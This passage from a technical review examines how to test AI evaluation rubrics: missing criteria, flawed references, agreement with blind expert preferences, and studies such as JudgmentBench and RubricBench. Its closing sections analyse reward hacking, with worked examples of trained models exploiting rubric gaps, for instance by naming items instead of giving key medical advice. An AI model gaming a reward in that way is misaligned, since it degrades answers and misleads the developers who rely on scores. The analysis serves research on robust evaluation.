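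That advantage matters most for missing criteria. Deleting half of the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric on average, and the lower count was by far the clearest sign of the deletion. The remaining criteria still looked relevant and essential. Someone with only the shortened rubric wouldn't know that it used to be longer, and a low count can have other causes, such as merged criteria. Merging also made the average criterion look more relevant, because each one touched more of the task. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that without an intact original, their diagnosis would require norms for what rubrics of a given kind usually look like.

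One of the measurements could be useful without the original. The simulated experts list the task's objectives and how important each one is, and a formula compares this with how the rubric distributes its points. The result worsened by only 0.38 standard deviations when criteria were deleted, and by the same amount when criteria became too rigid or too easy to fake. The measurement also depends on GPT-5.5 listing the right objectives, since it in effect compares the rubric with a reference that a model wrote.

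### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Computing recall assumes that the reference is correct. In the RubricCraft audit, the benchmark's reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. The audit covered only tasks where varied attempts had led to a repair, and disagreement with a wrong solution is one cause of repairs, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It does show that a reference is worth rechecking when several different models disagree with it.

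Expert rubrics contain errors too. Lee and colleagues found one in 3 of the 45 they examined most closely:

| Company | Error in the expert rubric |
|---|---|
| Shake Shack | Includes two kinds of expense in a profit measure that excludes both |
| Intel | States that revenue fell in two divisions in 2024, when it grew in both |
| Tesla | Gives a third-quarter sales figure as the fourth-quarter one |

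Analysts found the Tesla error only when they reviewed the rubrics, so there may be other errors. Under the strict matching rule, a rubric that repeated the error would have higher recall than the same rubric with the correct Tesla figure.

A reference rubric can also contain criteria that don't belong. Three in-house analysts compared the expert and generated rubrics for those 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. They preferred the generated rubrics most often on the benchmark FrontierFinance, in 42 of 45 judgments, even though recall was lowest there, at 40.7 percent under the strict rule. The analysts objected that some of FrontierFinance's expert criteria rewarded facts the question hadn't asked for. Leaving out such criteria improves a rubric even though it lowers recall.

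Incomplete references are a more common problem and harder to notice. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAgent*, warn that human-written criteria may leave out much of what matters, so they use recall only as a rough guide to what people consider important. Checking the criteria in a reference for errors doesn't reveal which important ones are missing.

Criterion recall has the same weakness as the overlap between two experts' lists of flaws. A recall of 75 percent means that the tested rubric contains about 75 percent of everything worth checking only if the reference is a fair sample of those things. Suppose 40 things are worth checking in a response, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and both rubric writers think only of obvious ones. The tested rubric has 15 of them and the reference has 12, with 9 in both. Recall is 9/12, or 75 percent, but the tested rubric contains only 15 of the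 40, or 38 percent.

High recall is therefore much weaker evidence than low recall. If the tested rubric lacks a valid reference criterion, it has a real gap, even if the reference is itself incomplete. But if neither physician thinks of painkillers, their two warfarin rubrics can match perfectly, and a response that calls ibuprofen safe will lose no points under either.

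## Checking rubric scores against blind expert preferences

Comparing rubric scores with blind expert preferences can reveal problems that the rubric's criteria miss. For example, a physician comparing two replies may reject the one that calls ibuprofen safe, even if the rubric doesn't mention ibuprofen. In the test, experts choose the better of two responses to the same prompt without seeing the rubric, the scores or which system wrote each response. The tester then counts how often they chose the response with the higher rubric score.

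### Counting ties

A rubric often gives both responses the same score. The tester can drop such a pair, count it as half right, or count it as wrong, and the choice can change the success rate considerably. *AD4EDU* (2026) is a benchmark of audio descriptions of university lectures for blind and low-vision students. Its rubric judge scored one version higher in 72 percent of the pairs that differed in a known defect, and was right in 88.3 percent of those. Its success rate is 88 percent if ties are dropped, 78 percent if they count as half right, and 64 percent if they count as wrong. Counting ties as half right gives the fairest single figure because tossing a coin to settle them would get the same credit on average, but readers also need to know how many pairs tied.

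Responses with tied scores can still differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of pairs. For tied pairs where a reference standard preferred one response, the model usually picked a winner when it compared the two directly, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time.

Experts also declare ties, most often when two systems are close in quality, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). Dropping ties therefore leaves the easier comparisons and inflates the rubric's measured agreement with experts. The experts' agreement with each other also depends on how ties are counted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank AI-written reports on computer science questions. Two experts agreed on 55.0 percent of pairs if a tie declared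 by only one of them counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9 percent under a looser rule. The paper describes the looser rule as giving half credit for such ties, but that could raise 55.0 percent to at most 77.5 percent, so the 82.9 percent figure is doubtful.

### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Because experts disagree, even a perfect rubric can't match all their choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time on average. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the experts' choices. Its rubric generator reached 65.68 percent, which looks close to that limit.

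The real limit may be higher. Suppose all pairs are equally hard, and each expert independently picks the better response with probability $q$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A perfect rubric always favors the better response and so matches one expert's choice with probability $q$, which is

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

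For $a = 0.714$, this gives 83 percent. At the other extreme, if experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect rubric would match one expert only 71.4 percent of the time. The ceiling is somewhere between these figures. If the test uses the majority choice of three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92 percent.

The formula helps explain an odd result in *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides. An automated judge matched people's choices 72.4 percent of the time, although two people matched each other only 59.1 percent of the time. With $a = 0.591$, the ceiling for equally hard pairs is 71 percent, so the judge may be close to it. The comparison is rough because the rate for people comes from only 154 pairs.

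It also matters whose preferences the tester collects. In a study by Lyu and colleagues, physicians who rejudged pairs of medical answers agreed with the original users' choices in only 60 to 64 percent of cases.

### JudgmentBench

JudgmentBench, the legal dataset built by Yang and colleagues, compares rubric scoring with preferences on 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics come from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level by specifying how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced the response should be.

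The 51 participating lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. They alternated between the two methods from task to task. In one, a lawyer scored a response from each level against the rubric. In the other, the lawyer chose the better response in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

The study measures how well each method recovers the quality ranking the prompts were meant to create. It doesn't directly measure how often rubric scores match an expert's choices, because no lawyer used both methods on the same task.

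| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all judgments on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate: share of individual comparisons that favor the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship. The win rate counts a tie in rubric scores as half a win. Preferences did better by 0.758 on rank correlation but by only 0.127 on win rate.

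The main reason is that pooling preferences reduces random error. Each pair of levels in each task has 17 preferences on average. If each preference is right with probability 0.669, independently of the others, the majority is right 93 percent of the time. If the probability were 0.542, the majority would be right only 64 percent of the time. The rank correlation magnifies this difference because there are only three levels, and swapping two neighboring ones lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The win rate is a better measure of how far a single judgment can be trusted.

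Pooling scores can't remove an error that every grader shares. If a rubric lacks a criterion, all its graders ignore the same quality, and averaging more of their scores only estimates the wrong ranking more precisely.

The rubrics seem to have done poorly because their individual criteria captured little of the difference between the levels. In about three quarters of the comparisons between responses from different levels, both responses earned the same points on a given criterion. Excellent responses earned more than intermediate ones in 14.1 percent of comparisons and fewer in 10.5 percent. The criteria may omit qualities that lawyers value, or the levels may have differed more in presentation than in substance.

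### How much of the advantage is length

In 99.3 percent of the original comparisons, the response meant to be better was also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker response in some pairs to be the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs again. They chose the response meant to be better 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent before the change.

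A simple model separates the effect of length, $L$, from the effect of everything else, $Q$. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these equations gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About 66 percent of the original advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. If length were balanced, lawyers would choose the excellent response 57.0 percent of the time, which is close to the rubrics' overall win rate of 54.2 percent. However, length may have raised the rubric scores too, because longer responses have more chances to satisfy criteria.

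Some of the 66 percent may not be bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten responses may have gained substance along with words. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 94 percent.

The constructed levels are an imperfect standard for other reasons. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. Lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues about which level was better in only 66.2 percent of cases, although they usually saw different versions of the responses. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher level only 55.7 percent of the time. They may have judged less carefully or valued things that the prompts did not vary.

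JudgmentBench is good evidence that these rubrics separated these responses poorly. It is weaker evidence that they missed what makes legal work good.

### Four causes of a disagreement

If reply X gets a higher rubric score than reply Y but the expert prefers Y, the disagreement has four possible causes, each with its own check.

| Cause | Example | Check | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
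| Grader error | The grader credits X with advice it doesn't contain | Regrade with a stronger grader or a panel | Y now scores higher |
| Wrong weights | X leads only because of easy formatting criteria | Refit the weights to some of the preferences and test them on the rest | Agreement rises on the pairs held back |
| Noisy or biased preference | The expert misread X, or likes Y because it is longer | Repeat the judgment with other experts, and again with lengths matched | The choice changes |
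| Missing criterion | X calls ibuprofen safe | Ask experts for their reasons and match these to the criteria | No criterion covers the reason |

In JudgmentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 favored the higher-level response 89.0 percent of the time when it compared responses directly, but its win rate was 46.5 percent when it regraded them with the rubrics. Better graders therefore don't seem to be enough to fix the rubric scores, although the model may have relied on length in the direct comparisons.

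How much the weights matter can depend on the grader. When GPT-5.4 graded the responses, excellent ones scored higher on average than intermediate ones on only 37 percent of tasks. This rose to 83 percent when Yang and colleagues removed the penalties, because the excellent responses had earned more points but also lost more to penalties. When the lawyers graded, the same change raised the figure only from 57 to 63 percent.

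Some disagreements between the rubric and the experts can't come from the weights. If both replies get the same verdict on every criterion, they get the same score under any weights. If X does at least as well as Y on every criterion, no sensible weights can put Y ahead, even if the experts prefer it. Once the tester has confirmed the verdicts and the preference, pairs like these are the best place to look for missing criteria.

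Refitted weights also need expert review. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) argues that fitting weights to human scores changes the grading standard, so an examiner must approve the result. If experts favor long replies, refitting will give more weight to criteria that long replies tend to meet.

Another way to separate grader error from a missing criterion is to ask experts about the same quality the automatic score is meant to measure, as Hwang and colleagues did. One of their scores measures whether a report covers the content a good answer needs. In one experiment, it matched experts' overall preferences on only 25.0 percent of pairs, but it matched their separate ratings of content coverage on 58.3 percent. The overall preferences alone would have made the grader look much worse than it was. Experts evidently based those preferences on other qualities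 too, and they differed in which qualities they gave weight to.

For disagreements that remain after these checks, the tester asks experts to explain their choices before they see the rubric. Other people then match the reasons to the criteria, as they would match listed flaws. A reason such as "X tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe" shows directly what the rubric is missing.

However, experts may not know all the reasons for their preferences. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written literature surveys, finds signs that headings and section titles influenced experts even when they were judging content. Few experts would mention headings if asked to explain their choice. This is a reason to add the proposed criterion and test whether agreement improves on new pairs.

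### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the criteria by changing the rubric while keeping the grader the same. The researchers selected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, favoring pairs that are hard to judge. In many of these, the rejected response is better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses.

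The researchers tested seven models as graders. The table shows how often four of them chose the response that people had preferred.

| Grader | No rubric | Rubric the model wrote | Rubric people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven graders were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. One prompt asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favors a response that invents a rate of 3 percent.

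Another experiment comes close to directly measuring how much missing criteria reduce grading accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4 percent when it graded with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, and 85.3 percent with up to eight. Generating more model-written rubrics for each prompt brought no comparable gain, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent with 4 rubrics to 46.8 percent with 32. This is consistent with the due-diligence tasks, where generating more criteria in the same way added little recall.

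Even with human rubrics, the best grader got about 15 percent of the pairs wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the grader, which often ignored a criterion it had just found unmet. One of their examples looks more like a gap in the rubric. Two replies about drinking water both met every criterion. A grader that kept to the rubric would have declared a tie, but this one made up another reason to prefer one of them.

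These gains probably overstate what better criteria would achieve on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose pairs on which superficial judgments tend to fail. This choice is also why some graders without a rubric did worse than chance. The preferences also come from existing datasets rather than from a panel of specialists in each subject.

### Evidence from grading law exams

The studies in Nagl's survey are more favorable to rubrics than JudgmentBench is. Nagl judges that a task-specific rubric improves an automatic grader's agreement with human graders more than anything else does. For example, Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four US law exams. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a simple prompt. Comparing answers in pairs using the rubric was no better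 than scoring them one at a time.

Nagl suggests two reasons why JudgmentBench got a different result. Its prompts changed every quality at once, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they address, which rubrics capture well. Also, nobody had checked the JudgmentBench rubrics against graded answers. Both points are reasonable, but a high correlation with a professor who wrote the rubric partly measures how consistently the professor applies it. It doesn't show that another expert would find the rubric complete.

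Legal graders also disagree widely. In a German mock exam where 15 or 16 people graded each answer, the highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968, the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades. Testing a rubric against one expert's choices is therefore much less informative than testing it against a panel's.

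Expert preferences might not reveal that a rubric passes responses experts would fail. Karp and colleagues had a model grade three model-written rulings from an exam for a Polish public-procurement appeals board, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model awarded them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the examining committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. An expert comparing two of these rulings would still have had to choose one, and a rubric could match that choice while passing both.

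### Whether preferences deserve to be the standard

The best argument for using preferences as the standard is that they don't depend on anyone's list of criteria. Comparing responses also seems easier than scoring them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on several qualities and agreed more closely when comparing two paintings than when scoring each separately. This held in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality.

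However, experts can prefer one response to another even when neither is acceptable. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 blind preferences from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers on separate criteria. The top-ranked model by preference, GPT-OSS-120B, was rated as failing on harmlessness 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked lower. The models answered different mixes of questions, so this comparison is unreliable, but a high rank didn't guarantee a low failure rate.

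The same study gives less reason to distrust expert preferences than its title suggests. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians chose between two answers and also rated both. The chosen answer had a lower harmlessness rating than the other in only 4.0 percent of cases and a lower accuracy rating in 2.1 percent. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer was rated no more harmless in 46.0 percent of cases, but that figure includes pairs rated equally harmless, where the clinician had to choose on other grounds. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The researchers call the first three "surface" features, which seems a poor label for completeness, since leaving out a warning can be dangerous.

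A majority preference can also hide a defensible minority view. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exams in which three examiners disagreed on how to read an ambiguous grading rule. Most of the 26 model judges scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading.

Preferences are therefore more useful for finding faults in a rubric than for certifying it. If several experts independently choose the lower-scoring response, and the disagreement with the scores remains after regrading, refitting and length matching, the rubric probably misses some aspect of quality. Agreement between scores and preferences is much weaker evidence about coverage.

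### Why agreement can coexist with large gaps

Suppose the ordinary flaws in each response have a total severity of 2, and the rubric catches all of them. One response in 20 also contains a dangerous error with a severity of 40, which the rubric never catches. The dangerous errors add 40/20 = 2 to the average severity per response, so the rubric's flaw coverage is 50 percent.

If 5 percent of responses have the dangerous error, exactly one response will have it in 9.5 percent of random pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Suppose the rubric matches experts on 80 percent of the other pairs. If experts always reject the dangerous response, a rubric that caught the error would match them on all the pairs where only one response has it, while a rubric that missed it would match them on about half.

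| Rubric | Flaw coverage | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the dangerous error | 100% | 0.905 × 80% + 0.095 × 100% = 82% |
| Misses the dangerous error | 50% | 0.905 × 80% + 0.095 × 50% = 77% |

Missing half of the total severity lowers agreement by only 5 points. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the test would probably not reveal the gap. A tester could find it more easily by looking separately at pairs where the rubric scores are close but experts strongly prefer one response.

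Agreement with experts is even easier to reach when ranking whole systems, because a few common mistakes can be enough to separate a weak system from a strong one. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the correlation between automatic scores and expert preferences was 0.40 across six systems, and 0.70 after excluding one system whose reports the researchers had reformatted. For individual reports, it was only 0.25.

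Agreement is also higher when responses differ greatly in quality. The judge in *ReFigBench* matched human choices 87.0 percent of the time when its scores were more than ten points apart, but only about half the time when they were within two points. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem when it used clinicians' rubrics to rank ten AI outputs for each case. The median correlation between two clinicians' rankings fell from 0.47 to 0.57 in earlier experiments to 0.38 to 0.43 in later ones, when outputs were better and most scores were near the maximum. Once most responses meet nearly all the criteria, the rubric doesn't cover most of the remaining differences in quality.

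## Why missing criteria matter more under optimization

When a developer uses a rubric only to compare finished responses, a missing criterion makes some scores wrong but doesn't change the responses. When the score becomes a training reward, the missing criterion also affects what the model learns to write. The argument that this lowers quality has three premises:

1. Some parts of a response's quality have no criterion.
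2. Training makes a model write whatever raises the score.
3. The parts of quality compete for limited space and effort.

If all three premises are true, training leads a model to put too little into the parts of a response that the rubric doesn't score. In the warfarin example, a model that uses its words on the three things the rubric rewards has fewer left for a warning about painkillers. The first premise is well supported, since most of the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted had no relevant criterion. Economists studied the other two long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric.

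### Paying for measured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

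Whether a bonus backfires depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose the tests measure basic skills without error, nothing measures thinking skills, and teachers continue to teach some of both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of basic skills then reduces to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\, d$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of basic skills and of thinking skills, and $d$ is how many units of thinking skills a teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. Suppose $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1. The best bonus is then 0.5 if $d$ is 0.5, and zero if $d$ is 1. If teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, $d$ is negative and the best bonus is greater than 1.

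Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The result has three main conditions:

- The builder's cost depends only on total effort, so effort on one task can replace effort on the other.
- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder puts no effort into the unmeasured qualities.
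- The builder will do some work without a bonus, and will then divide it as the homeowner prefers.

Under these conditions, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, because even a small bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

A fixed wage corresponds roughly to not using the rubric score as a reward, and the builder's willingness to work without a bonus corresponds to what a model has learned before rubric training. The result isn't a general argument against training on rubrics, because it depends on one task fully displacing the other.

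### How a partial objective can help and then harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the attributes people value. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

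That final state need not be bad, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any chosen level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. The theorem doesn't apply literally to rubrics, because there is a limit to how bad a reply to a patient can be. The harm from a missing criterion still depends on how far the unscored part can fall.

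Their example is a website that ranks content for its users. The site's value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the objective includes only ad revenue and quality of engagement, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The table shows this with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

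| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, ad revenue and engagement are so low that moving resources to them is worthwhile. After the midpoint, each gain in the objective is worth less than what is given up for it, and the final total is lower than the initial one.

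Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the early gain holds more generally. Suppose the objective contains the attributes for which extra resources currently do the most good, and the system doesn't waste resources. Then any improvement in the objective also raises total value, as long as the system stays close enough to where it started. People can prolong the gains by changing the objective as priorities change. An incomplete rubric can likewise be useful early in training and harmful later.

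### Effective weights and the distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI training. In their model, quality has $N$ parts and the evaluation scores only $K$ of them. A model divides a fixed budget of effort among the parts. Part $i$ has a true value $w_i$, and the evaluation gives it a weight $r_i$ if it scores that part. The trained model behaves as if each part had the effective weight

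$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if part } i \text{ is scored} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the designers' actual aims, drives the model's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the model behaves with and without evaluation. Their distortion index for each part is its effective weight divided by its true value, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$. The index is $1-\lambda$ for every unscored part and higher for every scored part.

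The theorem assumes that more effort always improves a part, but with diminishing returns. Each unscored part then gets less effort than it would in the best allocation, unless that allocation also gives it none. Total quality is therefore lower than the same budget could achieve.

Suppose a response has four equally valuable parts, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The budget is 4, and the rubric scores three of the parts at their true value. The model then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, so the unscored part gets

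$$e = \frac{4\,(1-\lambda)^2}{3 + (1-\lambda)^2}$$

| Weight on the score ($\lambda$) | Effort on each scored part | Effort on the unscored part | Quality of the scored parts | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 3.33 | 3.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.013 | 3.46 | 3.57 |

As the weight on the score rises, the scored parts improve while total quality falls. Adding the missing criterion would restore the total to 4, a gain of 0 when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.12 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and 0.43 when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

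The example also shows that a scored part can get too much effort without its index being above 1, contrary to Wang and Huang's interpretation of their index. Here the scored parts have an index of exactly 1, yet effort on each rises from 1 to 1.23 or more because effort moves to them from the unscored part. The index is useful for comparing equally valuable parts, but 1 isn't the dividing line between too little effort and too much.

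### How well the argument holds up

The theorem compares the trained model with the best possible allocation of effort, but an untrained model may be far from that allocation. Suppose an untrained model puts half of its budget of 4 into repetition and divides the rest evenly among the four parts. Its total quality is 2.83. If training eliminates the repetition and sets $\lambda$ at 0.9, total quality rises to 3.57, although the quality of the unscored part falls from 0.71 to 0.12. The theorem is therefore compatible with training that makes responses better overall, even though Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium".

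Whether optimizing against a rubric makes responses worse is an empirical question, and the results vary. Mahmoud and colleagues found that unscored qualities declined as rubric scores rose. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained medical model to the trained one, but nearly always preferred the trained model for writing.

The parts of quality may also improve together instead of competing. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubrics for science questions also improved from 33.5 to 38.8 percent correct on a separate science test that used no rubric. The gain is about 10 of the test's 198 questions, so chance may explain some of it. The test also measures only correct answers, not qualities such as brevity or tone.

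Even a small spillover can greatly reduce the loss in quality. Suppose that in the four-part example, a tenth of the effort on each scored part also counts toward the unscored one. If the model maximizes only the score, total quality is 4.10 out of a possible 4.16. The shortfall is less than 2 percent, compared with 13 percent without the spillover. Wang and Huang acknowledge that correlated parts weaken the distortion, but note that some shortfall remains unless the correlation is perfect.

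The budget isn't necessarily fixed either, because a model can write longer responses. But extra length does little for a part that receives almost none of the effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, the budget in the example would have to grow from 4 to 301 for the unscored part to return to an effort of 1, and the response would be too long well before then.

Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the true improvement over the starting model. If $r$ is the correlation between the training reward and true quality, the bound is $r$ times the expected training reward, minus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. At a correlation of 0.9, the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.44. At 0.6, they are 0.6 and 0.8,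 so the guaranteed improvement is smaller and disappears sooner. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, however, a penalty on distance from the starting model restored the medical model's quality only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

Finally, training can reinforce a flaw only if the model sometimes produces it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this mathematically for a simplified model with a single prompt. They sort errors in the reward into three kinds:

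- **Harmful errors** attract the model to bad responses or slow its progress toward good ones.
- **Benign errors** have almost no effect. One example is a wrong reward for a response that the starting model almost never writes. Another is a wrong reward that is still below the model's initial average, because training doesn't usually reinforce below-average responses.
- **Beneficial errors** give mediocre responses less reward than they deserve, which can keep the model from getting stuck on them.

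A missing criterion can cause any of these errors. The response that calls ibuprofen safe scores 0.81, so training reinforces it if the average is 0.6 but not if the average is 0.9. An omission might even help if a rubric gives no credit for "ask your doctor" and a model often writes only that, because training would then favor specific advice more strongly. Rarity also protects less as training continues, because a flaw must be increasingly rare for Shang and colleagues' guarantee to hold.

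### Why coverage alone doesn't determine exposure

Exposure is how much real quality can be lost when responses are optimized against a given rubric. It depends on how strongly the model responds to the score as well as on the rubric's coverage. Wang and Huang's original distortion index includes the strength of this response, but the software version that Nadaf (2026) describes in *reward-lens* leaves it out. That version measures how well an evaluation covers each part of quality and treats poor coverage of a part as a prediction that training will exploit it.

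Wang and Huang make a similar inference about models that use tools, such as search engines and calculators. They assume that quality depends on how well a model uses each tool and how well it combines them. If every pair of tools interacts, quality has 55 parts with 10 tools and 210 parts with 20. A developer who covers five parts per tool would cover 91 percent of the parts with 10 tools but only 48 percent with 20. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion grows without limit as models get more tools. But this conclusion depends on how much the uncovered combinations matter, and many might hardly affect the result.

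Flaw coverage avoids part of this problem because it weights flaws by severity, but training changes how often each flaw occurs. That change depends most on whether committing the flaw earns points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in various ways and measured how an ordinary rubric reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward, in points |
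|---|---|
| Paraphrase it without changing the meaning | About +1 |
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The score changes for the needless test and the deleted advice are no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. Naming an item is easy, whereas giving the right advice may require medical reasoning that the model can't do reliably, so a reward that adds up points favors naming more items over improving the advice.

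The harm from an uncaught flaw also depends on which responses contain it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward's accuracy on the best responses largely determines how well training turns out. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reward ranks the best 10 percent of responses in reverse order, and another does the same to the worst 10 percent, so both are wrong about the same share of responses. If a developer keeps only the response with the highest reward, they get one with a quality of 0.9 using the first reward and the best response using the second. An uncaught flaw is therefore more dangerous in training when it occurs in otherwise excellent responses than when it occurs in responses that would score badly anyway.

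### Two rubrics with equal coverage

This invented example combines severity, the points a flaw earns and the extent of training. In a sample of 200 replies about warfarin, the flaws have a total severity of 400. Rubric J penalizes wrong advice about painkillers but has no criterion on jargon. Rubric P penalizes jargon but gives 4 of its 20 points for stating whether common painkillers are safe with warfarin, even if the statement is false. Before training, 20 of the replies include such a statement, and 10 of those are wrong. Each rubric misses flaws with a total severity of 80, so both have a flaw coverage of 80 percent.

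Suppose training maximizes the score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a feature adds $\Delta$ to the score and replies with and without it are otherwise alike, ideal training changes its odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{k\Delta}$$

The optimization pressure $k$ is higher when the penalty is weaker. A statement about painkillers adds 4/20, or 0.2, to the score under Rubric P. Jargon adds nothing under Rubric J.

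| | Rubric J | Rubric P |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught flaw | Unexplained jargon | Calls an unsafe painkiller safe |
| Severity of each flaw | 2 | 8 |
| Replies with the flaw before training | 40 | 10 |
| Uncaught severity before training | 80 | 80 |
| After light training ($k = 5$) | 80 | 186 |
| After moderate training ($k = 10$) | 80 | 361 |
| After heavy training ($k = 20$) | 80 | 687 |

Under Rubric P, heavy training makes the dangerous advice more than eight times as common, because the model learns to mention painkillers but not which ones are safe. The calculation assumes half of the statements about painkillers are still wrong after training. The other half are correct and help patients, so the net harm is smaller than it appears from the table.

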